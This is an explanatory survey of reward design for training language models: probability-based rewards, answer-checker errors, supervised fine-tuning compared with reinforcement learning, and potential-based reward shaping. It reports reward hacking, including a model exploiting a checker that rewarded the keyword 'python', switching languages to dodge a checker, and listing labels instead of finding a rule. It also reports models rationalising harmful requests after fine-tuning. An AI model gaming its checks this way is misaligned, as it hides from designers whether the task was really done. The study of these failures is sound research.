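In one training example from Xiao and colleagues, the reference answer was 14. An answer of 14 earned a reward of 0.752, 13 earned 0.313 and 94 earned almost nothing. They say 13 earned more than 94 because it is closer to 14, but the reward formula doesn't measure the distance between numbers. A better explanation may be that reasoning leading to 13 often comes close to producing 14, for example when the model miscounts by one.

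The reward can also fail to distinguish a contradiction from a paraphrase. If the model assigns "Yes" and "No" equal probability after everything it writes, both earn 0.5, and training on this reward doesn't teach it which is right. Exact match would still score the two answers differently.

Xiao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on either 50,000 general questions or 7,500 mathematics problems. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks.

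| Reward | General questions, 4B model | General questions, 8B model | Mathematics, 4B model | Mathematics, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30.8% | 38.9% | 30.8% | 38.9% |
| Exact match | 46.5% | 49.5% | 40.5% | 44.7% |
| VeriFree | 44.9% | 48.4% | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| Language-model checker | 47.7% | 51.8% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Rule-based checker | 47.6% | 51.7% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
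| Conditional expectation | 48.7% | 52.3% | 47.6% | 50.8% |
| Conditional expectation and rules, averaged | 49.0% | 52.5% | 48.2% | 51.4% |

The new reward beat both checkers by 0.5 to 1.1 points on general questions and roughly matched the rule-based checker in mathematics. With 16 samples, training the smaller model on general questions took 67.4 hours, compared with 57.5 hours for the language-model checker. Using four samples reduced this to 55.6 hours and still gave an average score of 48.0%.

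VeriFree did worse than exact match on general questions but better in mathematics. Both rewards have the same average, so implementation details seem to matter at least as much as the objective. VeriFree also scored below the language-model checker in all four columns, so the advantage Zhou and colleagues found for their larger models may not hold in other training set-ups.

### Errors of answer checkers

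Rule-based checkers tend to reject correct answers, while checkers based on language models tend to accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors. In mathematics, rule-based checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected 7% to 14% of correct ones. On general science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers. Small differences in settings can also change the results substantially. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten correct answers.

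Language models used as checkers accept wrong answers more often than rule-based checkers do. On one set of mathematics problems, a language-model checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Some language models approve a response containing only a colon.

If FP is the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and FN the share of correct answers that it rejects, a correct answer earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP. The difference is

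J = 1 − FP − FN

J is 0.50 for the language-model checker above and 0.90 for the rule-based one. When errors are random, the speed of learning is proportional to J, and learning goes in the wrong direction if J is negative. A model can tolerate many random errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when none were. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were reversed.

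Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a checker that wrongly rewarded the keyword "python" reduced the success rate from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the keyword worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. Overall error rates measured before training can miss such a weakness because the model may rarely use the keyword at first.

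Rejecting correct answers can also change a model's behavior. When a checker rejected answers in English, a model learned to answer in Chinese. A small language model recovers some of the lost rewards by reviewing only the answers that the rules reject. In one system this added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower.

Probability rewards don't need a separate checker, and they can rank answers well. Yu and colleagues had people label eight responses to each of 50 general questions, then measured how often each reward ranked a correct response above a wrong one. The mean token probability did so about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a language-model checker and 61% for rules. On mathematics, rules reached 95%, so probability rewards had only a small advantage there.

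These rewards still depend on the reference answer being right. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with the model's own mistakes. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong.

### Right answers from unsound reasoning

All of these rewards measure whether reasoning leads to the reference answer, not whether it is valid. In the apple example, attempts with a slip contribute 0.04 of the total probability of 0.22, so 18% of correct answers come from unsound reasoning. If the problem were multiple choice and the model guessed among four options after a slip, this share would rise to 53%.

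Training can still favour sound reasoning when lucky guesses are rewarded, because sound reasoning would earn 0.9 on average in the multiple-choice version and a guess would earn 0.25. An unsound method that reliably gets the right answer is a greater danger. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic task where models had to infer a general rule, but the checker tested only the labels they predicted. After reinforcement learning, one model listed labels on up to 74% of the hard tasks instead of finding a rule.

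Zhou and colleagues object that the log-probability reward can make this problem worse. If the model's reasoning ends in "a total of 7 apples" and the reference answer is 6, the part of the update that trains the answer still pushes the model at full weight towards writing 6, so the model could learn to contradict its own reasoning. In the running example, the probability reward would give this push a weight of only 0.05.

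The objection is plausible, but the accuracy scores from Kwiatkowski and colleagues can't show whether it is right. A test that scores only the final answer gives full marks to a correct answer of 6, even when the reasoning before it contains "7 apples".

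## Copying demonstrations compared with learning from scores

Sometimes the designer has more than a final answer, such as a full written derivation or a recording of an expert driver's steering. These demonstrations can give the learner a label for every step, but a learner that only copies them can do badly once it acts on its own.

### Errors that compound

Suppose a program learns to steer a car by copying a recording of an expert. In the situations on the recording, it chooses the wrong action with probability ε = 0.001. Over a 100-step drive, it may average more than the 0.1 mistakes this rate implies, because one mistake can take the car off the road. The recording doesn't show what to do there, so the program may well make another mistake.

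In the worst case, the car never returns to the road. The probability that it is off the road at step t is then 1 − (1 − ε)^t. Summing these probabilities over all steps gives an average of 4.9 steps off the road in a drive of 100 steps and 18.8 in a drive of 200, so doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples that average.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a general limit. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the average total cost over T steps, then

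J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The first mistake can happen at any of T steps, with a probability of about ε at each, and can spoil at most T steps, so the expected extra loss is at most roughly εT². For some tasks the loss does grow with the square of the length, so no general guarantee can be much better.

Errors can also compound in a sequence of symbols. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item from the one before. During training the previous item is always correct, but in use it is the model's own prediction, so one error leads to more. With a training error rate of ε = 0.001, a sequence of 100 items contains 4.7 errors on average. A language model trained on written solutions also has to continue from its own earlier tokens, although it can sometimes correct a slip.

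### Labelling the learner's own situations

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is *DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the expert and train a policy on the recording.
2. Let the policy act, and save the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the correct action in each of those situations.
4. Add these labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
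5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the policy that performs best on validation.

The policy that DAgger finds has a different limit:

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate of the best available policy on all the situations collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always get the car back on the road within 3 steps, u is at most 3. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, uTε is then at most 0.3, while T²ε is 10. The guarantee requires about uT rounds of labelling. If mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears. ε may also differ between the two bounds, because the learner's situations can be harder to handle than the expert's.

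In one experiment, a human expert steered a kart around a video-game track that floats in space. Training on more of the expert's laps didn't reduce the number of falls off the track, because the laps were nearly identical and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds of training and never fell after 15.

The result was similar in Super Mario Bros. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before an obstacle. A policy trained only on the expert's play often got stuck right up against an obstacle, a situation missing from its training data. Policies trained with DAgger also reached that situation, but they received the expert's labels for it and learned to get past the obstacle.

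The benefit was smaller for reading handwritten words one letter at a time. A model that judged each letter separately got 82% right. Adding the previous letter as an input raised this to 83.6% when the model trained on correct previous letters, and to 85.5% with DAgger. A wrong previous letter changes only a small part of the input, so errors were less likely to compound.

DAgger addresses compounding errors using only labels, so these errors are a reason to practise in the learner's own situations, whether the feedback is labels or scores. Scores make this practice easier, because a program can score any finished attempt at a mathematics problem, while a DAgger expert would have to say how to continue from each of the model's unfinished and possibly mistaken derivations.

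### Three differences at once

Most comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning change three things at once: whether the signal is a label or a score, whose outputs the model trains on, and how varied those outputs are. The table shows typical versions of each method.

| Method | Signal | Source of the training data | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations | Label | An expert or a stronger model | Often one solution per problem |
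| DAgger | Label | An expert, in situations the learner reached | Grows with each round |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers | Score, used to select labels | The learner | Several attempts per problem |
| GRPO | Score | The learner | Several new attempts per problem, right and wrong |

If GRPO beats SFT, any of the three could be the reason. The signal may be the least important, since SFT can also be written as a policy gradient.

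### A test with changed rules

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in an influential paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some initial SFT, then continued training from the same point with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal compute.

In the card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model followed written directions through a city. It expressed its turns as compass directions during training ("northeast") and as relative directions in the test ("slightly left"). The prompt always included the current rule. Each task had a text version and a version with images.

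| Task under the changed rule | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The card scores are shares of problems solved, and the navigation scores are shares of individual steps that match the expert's.

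Changes in appearance gave the same pattern. When models trained on black suits were tested on red suits, reinforcement learning raised the score from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. Models trained on routes in New York were tested on 18 routes in nine cities. Reinforcement learning raised the score from 16.7% (3 routes) to 77.8% (14 routes), while SFT lowered it to 11.1% (2 routes).

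The harm from SFT is clear in these results, but the benefit of reinforcement learning varies and was only 3 to 3.5 points when the card rule changed. In navigation with images and changed directions, neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes.

The two methods also differed in how many tries they allowed during training. The SFT examples gave ideal answers at the first try, while the model trained with reinforcement learning could try each card problem up to five times and received a message from the checker after each failure. The test also allowed repeated tries. When Chu and colleagues varied the number of tries, the gain under the changed card rule was 5.99 points with ten tries and 0.48 with one. Much of the gain may therefore come from practice at revising answers.

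They tried to rule this out by running SFT on examples that included mistakes and the checker's messages. The score under the changed rule still fell, and they concluded that memorisation comes from SFT itself. This result makes it less likely that a lack of practice at revision explains all the harm. It doesn't separate the effect of the training signal from the effect of where the outputs came from, because the SFT model still learned from a fixed collection while the other model learned from its own latest attempts.

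In the navigation task, the reward was 1 when the model's action was correct at its current position and −1 when it was wrong. The designer therefore knew the correct action at every step, both when the model copied demonstrations and when it learned from scores. Comparisons of the two methods often don't hold this constant.

Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning depended on a suitable amount of SFT beforehand. Without SFT, every run on the text card game failed because the original model wrote long, unstructured answers that the checker couldn't use. Runs that started from a heavily overfitted SFT model failed too, because the model kept applying the rule from training.

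### What training makes a model forget

Training can also damage skills unrelated to the new task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared SFT and GRPO at equal performance on the new task. GRPO hardly changed scores on unrelated tests, while SFT lowered them substantially, most of all in mathematics.

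Their explanation is that many policies can solve a new task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model. They measure closeness with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For new probabilities q and original probabilities p, it is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q log(q / p)

The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and grows when q favours outputs that p made unlikely.

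Suppose the task is to say whether a handwritten digit is even or odd, and any even digit counts as a correct answer for a picture of a 4. The original model gives "4" a probability of 0.5, "8" a probability of 0.1 and "9" a probability of 0.4. Keeping only its correct answers leaves "4" and "8" in their original ratio, with probabilities of 0.83 and 0.17. The divergence from the original model is log(1/0.6), or 0.51. If a demonstrator happens to label the picture "8", SFT pushes the probability of "8" towards 1. A policy that always answers "8" is also always correct, but its divergence is log(1/0.1), or 2.30.

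Shenfeld and colleagues prove that selecting correct answers in this way gives the closest policy that is always right. They also prove that, under simplifying conditions, policy gradients converge to the closest such policy the model can represent.

They tested the idea by training a small network on a version of this digit task and measuring how much it forgot about recognising clothes. The divergence from the original model on the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. (This figure uses KL(p‖q), which swaps the two sets of probabilities in the version above. That version accounted for 93%.) The size of the changes to the network's weights accounted for only 34% to 58%. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71%.

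Two further results suggest that training on labels doesn't in itself cause forgetting. When Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels closest to the small network's original answers, SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on outputs from a model trained with reinforcement learning gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning itself.

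GRPO also differs from SFT in pushing the model away from wrong answers. To see whether this mattered, they trained the language model on the chemistry questions with four methods:

| | Learns from correct outputs only | Also learns from wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| **The model's own outputs** | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| **Outputs from elsewhere** | SFT | SimPO, which trains on pairs of right and wrong answers |

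Both methods in the top row preserved old skills better and stayed closer to the original model. Learning from wrong outputs made little difference. This is the clearest evidence that the source of the outputs matters, although it covers one task and one fairly small model. The result concerns forgetting more than how quickly a model learns. In Chaudhry's experiments, GRPO still learned the new task better than fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers.

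The source of the outputs could also explain why fine-tuning on reference proofs made Ma and colleagues' model worse at writing provably correct code.

### Longer training, better solutions and stronger models

"Generalising" has meant several things in these experiments. Chu and colleagues tested models on a rule that contradicts the training examples, while Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether models keep old skills. Generalising can also mean that practice in one subject improves performance in others. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that SFT can have this effect under the right conditions.

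In one study, researchers had Qwen3-32B write long solutions to 20,480 mathematics problems and kept only those with correct answers. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, a smaller model with no instruction training, on these solutions. After one pass through the data, they saw the usual pattern, in which mathematics improved a lot while other subjects improved little or got worse. They kept going for eight passes. Several scores outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and ended above the original model's. Researchers who stopped after one pass would have concluded that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) doesn't generalise.

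The model's responses also grew much longer early in training and became shorter as its scores recovered. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model copies the length of the solutions before it learns to use the reasoning in them.

The solutions themselves mattered a great deal. The table shows results after eight passes with different training data.

| Training data | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science | Following instructions |
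|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Long reasoning and final solutions | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same final solutions without the long reasoning | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Long reasoning about an arithmetic puzzle | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

The human solutions were often short and skipped steps, and training on them made the model worse at everything in the table. The arithmetic puzzle, in which the goal is to make a target number from a few given ones, involves little mathematics beyond basic calculation. Training on it still improved the model's performance in programming and science, presumably because its solutions show how to try an approach, check it and go back.

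Stronger models benefited more. With the same data and schedule, the 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, the 8- and 4-billion ones improved less, and the 1.7-billion one barely improved or got worse on every test. The smallest model's responses stayed long, as if it had learned only the length.

Models also picked up unwanted behavior from demonstrations of long reasoning, and complied with more harmful requests after training on them. Ren and colleagues detected reasoning that justified complying, such as calling a request educational, in 67.3% of the 14-billion-parameter model's responses. The figure was 31.0% after training on the same solutions without the long reasoning, and 6.3% before training.

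They also trained the 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and results on general abilities were mixed. This doesn't show that SFT is the better method, because the two runs used different amounts of compute and the solutions used for SFT came from a stronger model.

### Choosing labels the model could have written

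GRPO trains mainly on problems of medium difficulty because it skips those on which its attempts are all right or all wrong. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that this filtering explains part of GRPO's advantage over SFT. They had models that read images and text answer each training question eight times, and called a question hard if every answer was wrong. They then ran SFT separately on questions of each difficulty.

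SFT on hard questions raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on classifying photographs from 78.3% to 85.3%. But it lowered the model's score on artistic pictures of the kinds of object in a standard test set from 57.3% to 43.3%. SFT on medium questions raised both scores, to 85.5% and 58.7%. Lu and colleagues report that SFT without the hard questions generalised better than GRPO.

The source of the outputs may explain this too. The model sometimes gives the labeled answer to a medium question by itself, but it didn't give the labeled answer to a hard question in eight attempts. Leaving out hard questions therefore makes somebody else's labels resemble the model's own correct answers.

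### Matching the number of attempts

Reinforcement learning usually trains on many attempts at each problem, while SFT often trains on one solution. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when both use the same number per problem. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 17,391 mathematics problems, using eight attempts at each. They also fine-tuned the original model on solutions to the same problems, some from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and others from the GRPO-trained model.

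The table shows average scores out of 100 on twelve tests outside mathematics. The original model scored 33.8 and the GRPO-trained model 43.8.

| Source of the SFT solutions | One correct solution per problem | As many attempts as GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| GRPO-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

The best mixture took 70% of its solutions from the GRPO-trained model in the first column and 90% in the second.

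Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT with a good mixture can generalise better than reinforcement learning, but the evidence supports a tie more than a win for SFT. SFT's lead of 0.6 points is small relative to the standard errors of about 0.4 on each score, which don't include variation between training runs. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and GRPO scored 42.5.

The first column may also exaggerate SFT's weakness. On MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options, the model trained on the stronger model's solutions scored 1.1%, far below chance, probably because its answers weren't in a form the scoring program could read. Without this test and a closely related one, GRPO averages 44.7, compared with 41.7 for that model and 44.5 for the best mixture. GRPO's lead shrinks from 8.9 points to 3.0 over that model, and from 3.7 to 0.2 over the mixture.

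Matching the number of attempts meant including wrong ones. Of the 138,264 examples in each large collection, 98,641 had wrong final answers, and SFT trained the model to reproduce every example, right or wrong. This worked better than training on only the 39,623 correct ones, even when Hou and colleagues repeated the correct ones three times to use nearly as much compute. They suggest that many wrong attempts still contain useful steps.

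The researchers attribute the benefit of more attempts to the variety of solutions. A language model sorted the solutions into 138 methods, such as symmetry or modular arithmetic, and larger collections of solutions covered more of the rare methods. When the researchers removed solutions that used rare methods, a model trained on the rest used those methods less on new questions. On MMLU-Pro, the number of correct answers that used them fell from 108 to 40.

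A result from Ren and colleagues seems to conflict with this. With the same number of examples processed, eight passes through 2,500 solutions gave a science score of 59.9%, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%. The results may differ because Ren and colleagues used long solutions from a stronger model, and a learner may need to see such solutions repeatedly before it can imitate them. Variety also helped in their experiments when the number of passes was equal, with eight passes through the 20,000 solutions giving 63.3%.

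The scores from Hou and colleagues give a rough estimate of the effect of each of the three factors. With the larger collections, changing the source from the stronger model to the GRPO-trained one added 7.0 points. With the GRPO-trained model as the source, increasing the number and variety of attempts added 5.0 points. Replacing labels with scores added only 0.1 points when the source and number of attempts were similar.

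Reaching that last figure still required the scores. The GRPO-trained model generated most of the best mixture, so the designer had to finish reinforcement learning before SFT could match it.

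## Shaping rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged

If a learner rarely succeeds and nobody can demonstrate the task, the designer can also reward steps towards the goal. Researchers call this *reward shaping*.

The term "shaping" comes from animal training. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* traces it to "How to Teach Animals", an article by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, and describes shaping as reinforcing successive approximations to a target response. To teach a pigeon to peck a spot, Skinner first fed it for turning slightly towards the spot, then only for moving closer, and finally only for touching the spot with its beak.

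An animal trainer stops rewarding the early steps of a task once the animal has learned them. Designers of reinforcement learning systems often leave such rewards in place throughout training, so the learner may keep collecting them and never finish the task.

### Bonuses worth more than the goal

A corridor has five cells, numbered 0 to 4. The learner starts in cell 2 and tries to move one cell left or right at each step. Reaching cell 4 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With a discount γ of 0.9, walking straight to the goal has a return of 0.9, because the reward arrives at the second step.

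Now suppose the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step closer to the goal and charges nothing for stepping back. Walking straight to the goal is then worth 1 + 0.9 × (1 + 1) = 2.8. Pacing between cells 2 and 3 forever earns the bonus on every other step:

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

The best policy under the new reward never reaches the goal.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a learner to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a target 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the target but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because on each lap it earned rewards while heading towards the target and lost nothing while heading back.

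### Rewarding changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add rewards without changing which policies are best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which usually reflects how promising the state is. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that a policy is optimal with this extra reward if and only if it is optimal without it. This holds for any potential, even a badly chosen one, subject to a condition on how episodes end.

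In the corridor, we can set the potential to minus the distance to the goal, so cells 0 to 4 have potentials of −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. Moving from cell 2 to cell 3 adds 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1 to the original reward, and moving back subtracts 0.8. The final step into the goal adds 1.

| Policy | Original return | Total from shaping | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 0.9 | 2 | 2.9 |
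| Pace between cells 2 and 3 forever | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Walk to cell 0 and push against the wall forever | 0 | 2 | 2 |

To see why the total is always 2, write out the discounted shaping rewards for a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. The same happens to every later potential except the last, so after T steps the sum is

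γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the path never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to 0. It is also 0 if the episode ends in a state with a potential of 0, like the goal here. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the learner's actions can't affect it. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to every policy's return, so their ranking doesn't change. In a set of slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) adds that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal for the same reason.

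Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that going round in a loop can earn a nonzero reward under this kind of shaping, though people sometimes say it earns nothing. One trip from cell 2 to cell 3 and back earns 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.38, but it also delays all later rewards by two steps. Back in cell 2, the learner still has shaping rewards worth 2 ahead of it, which are worth only 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 when discounted to the start of the trip. Adding the 0.38 again gives 2.

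### Other safe rewards

Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the rewards that isn't potential-based, apart from multiplying them all by a positive number, may make a worse policy optimal "unless further assumptions are made" about the task. As Bahrpeyma notes, other kinds of extra reward aren't always harmful, but none is safe for every task.

For example, suppose the corridor's bonus for stepping closer is 0.2 instead of 1, and there is still no penalty for stepping back. This bonus isn't potential-based, but walking to the goal is worth 1.28 and pacing only 1.05, so the best policy is unchanged. If the goal were worth 0.5, walking to it would be worth 0.83, so pacing would be better.

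*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes every safe change for a given task. A new reward is safe if each state can be assigned a number Ψ(s) such that, for every originally optimal action, the average of the new reward plus γΨ(s′) equals Ψ(s). For every other action, that average must be less than Ψ(s). These conditions cover all potential-based shaping and many other changes, but checking them requires knowing which actions are optimal, and a designer who already knows that has little need for shaping.

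These other changes can also reorder the policies below the best one. With the bonus of 0.2, pacing forever is worth 1.05, slightly more than the 1.03 for walking to cell 0, waiting one step and then going to the goal. Skalse and colleagues suggest that preserving the whole order may be wise, since training often stops short of the optimum.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) starts with an arbitrary bonus and corrects it during training, using the learner's estimates of how good each action is. Bahrpeyma reports that on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, this correction preserved the benefit of an exploration bonus, while earlier potential-based corrections did not. The guarantee that the best behaviour stays unchanged assumes that training settles on a stable policy.

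### How an episode ends

If an episode ends in a state whose potential isn't 0, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) remains. The learner can influence where an episode ends, so this term can change which policy is best.

Suppose cells 0 to 3 have potentials equal to their numbers, the goal has a potential of 0, and the episode stops after five steps if the learner hasn't reached the goal. Shaping then lowers the return for walking straight to the goal by 2, to −1.1. A learner that paces for all five steps finishes in cell 3, so its return is 0.9⁵ × 3 − 2 = −0.23, and pacing is now the better policy.

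Grzes (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, solves this by treating the potential as 0 at the end of every episode, whatever the final state. The last step from cell 2 to cell 3 then receives a shaping reward of −2, and pacing receives the same total shaping reward as walking to the goal, −2. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the rule also applies to episodes cut off by a time limit.

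*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that if the final potential must be zero and only the goal earns a reward, every episode that misses the goal has the same shaped return. An attempt that ends next to the goal scores no better than one that ends far from it. The paper's method therefore keeps non-zero final potentials, giving up the strict guarantee that the best behaviour stays unchanged for a larger effect on learning speed.

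Potential-based shaping adds the same constant to the total reward of every attempt at a problem, which matters most for methods that score whole attempts. In GRPO, this constant cancels out, so the shaping can't help rank a group of failed attempts by their total rewards. It can still guide methods that use the reward at each step. Partial credit for failed programs can rank them because it rewards the state in which each attempt ended, which breaks the rule for potential-based shaping. For the same reason, partial credit can change which approach gets the highest reward.

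### Shaping as a head start

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that potential-based shaping does the same thing as changing a learner's initial estimates. The result concerns *Q-learning*, in which the learner keeps a table of *Q-values*. Each entry Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, the learner updates the entry:

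Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is the step size.

Compare two learners in the corridor, with minus the distance as the potential and α = 0.5. The first receives shaping rewards and starts with every Q-value at 0. The second receives no shaping rewards but starts with every Q-value equal to the potential of its state. Both move from cell 2 to cell 3:

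- For the first learner, the bracket is 1.1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1.1.
- For the second, it is 0 + 0.9 × (−1) − (−2) = 1.1.

Both learners raise their Q-value for stepping right by 0.55, the first to 0.55 and the second to −1.45. Wiewiora proves by induction that the two learners keep making identical changes as long as they have the same experiences. Their Q-values always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the actions' Q-values, so under these rules the two learners also behave identically.

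For a small task, the designer can therefore set the initial Q-values instead of changing the rewards. Bahrpeyma warns against extending this equivalence to neural networks without qualification. The equivalence also fails if the potential changes during training, but Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the best policy is still unchanged, provided that each state's potential is the same when the learner leaves it as when the learner arrived.

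The equivalence explains how shaping can slow learning without changing the best policy. If initial estimates are too low, the first tolerable action looks better than anything untried, so the learner repeats it. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that finding a goal can then take time exponential in the size of the task. If the estimates are too high, untried actions look attractive, and the time is only polynomial when actions have predictable effects.

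The corridor contains a trap of this kind. If the potential is minus the distance, a learner in cell 0 that pushes against the wall gets a reward of 0.9 × (−4) + 4 = 0.4. If it tries this before stepping right, pushing has a positive Q-value while stepping right still has a Q-value of 0. A learner that always takes the action with the highest Q-value will then keep pushing forever, and one that occasionally acts at random may take a long time to stop.

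### When shaping speeds learning

A natural choice of potential is the *optimal value* V\*(s), the highest expected return obtainable from state s. In the corridor, this is 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for cells 0 to 3, and 0 for the goal. The total reward for each step towards the goal is then 0, and every other step has a negative reward, such as −0.19 for stepping back from cell 3. So the learner can find the best action by looking only at the next reward.

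A designer who knew V\* would already have solved the task, so practical potentials approximate it. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues did this on a grid where every step cost 1 and an attempted move succeeded 80% of the time. A learner heading for the goal gets about 0.8 cells closer per step, so they used minus the distance divided by 0.8. (Distance is a poorer guide when there are obstacles in the way.)

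Even using V\* as the potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko tried this on a 25-by-25 grid with different initial Q-values. With initial values of 1 or −1, the learner had not converged after 100,000 steps. With initial values of 0, it improved quickly but took much longer to stabilise, because untried actions looked as good as the best ones. Changing the initial value by 0.01 solved this.

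The reason is that when all Q-values start at Q₀, the first update raises an action's estimate only if its reward, including shaping, is above (1 − γ)Q₀. When Q₀ is 1 and γ is 0.9, the reward has to exceed 0.1. With V\* as the potential, even the best actions earn 0, so the learner lowers its estimate of them and turns to other actions first.

It is difficult to control the initial estimates of a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. Adding a constant c to the potential of every state except the final ones changes each ordinary shaping reward by −(1 − γ)c. This has no effect on the best policy, but it can change which actions look good early on. In the corridor, a shift of 4 removes the trap at the wall and creates a new problem at the goal:

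| Step | Reward with Φ = minus the distance | Reward after adding 4 to cells 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing against the wall in cell 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Cell 2 to cell 3 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Cell 3 back to cell 2 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Cell 3 to the goal, including the original reward | 2 | −2 |

Walking to the goal is still worth 0.9 more than pacing forever, but a learner that first enters the goal receives −2 and may avoid it for a while. Müller and Kudenko warn about this side effect, which makes the shift less suitable when episodes are short or when it matters which final state the learner reaches. They found that a well-chosen shift could help on grids and on two standard control tasks with neural networks.

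Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, looked more broadly at rewards that share the same best policy. They generated about 10 million random reward functions for a small grid and found that about 5,000 made the intended policy optimal. Q-learning learned that policy much faster with some of the 5,000 than with others.

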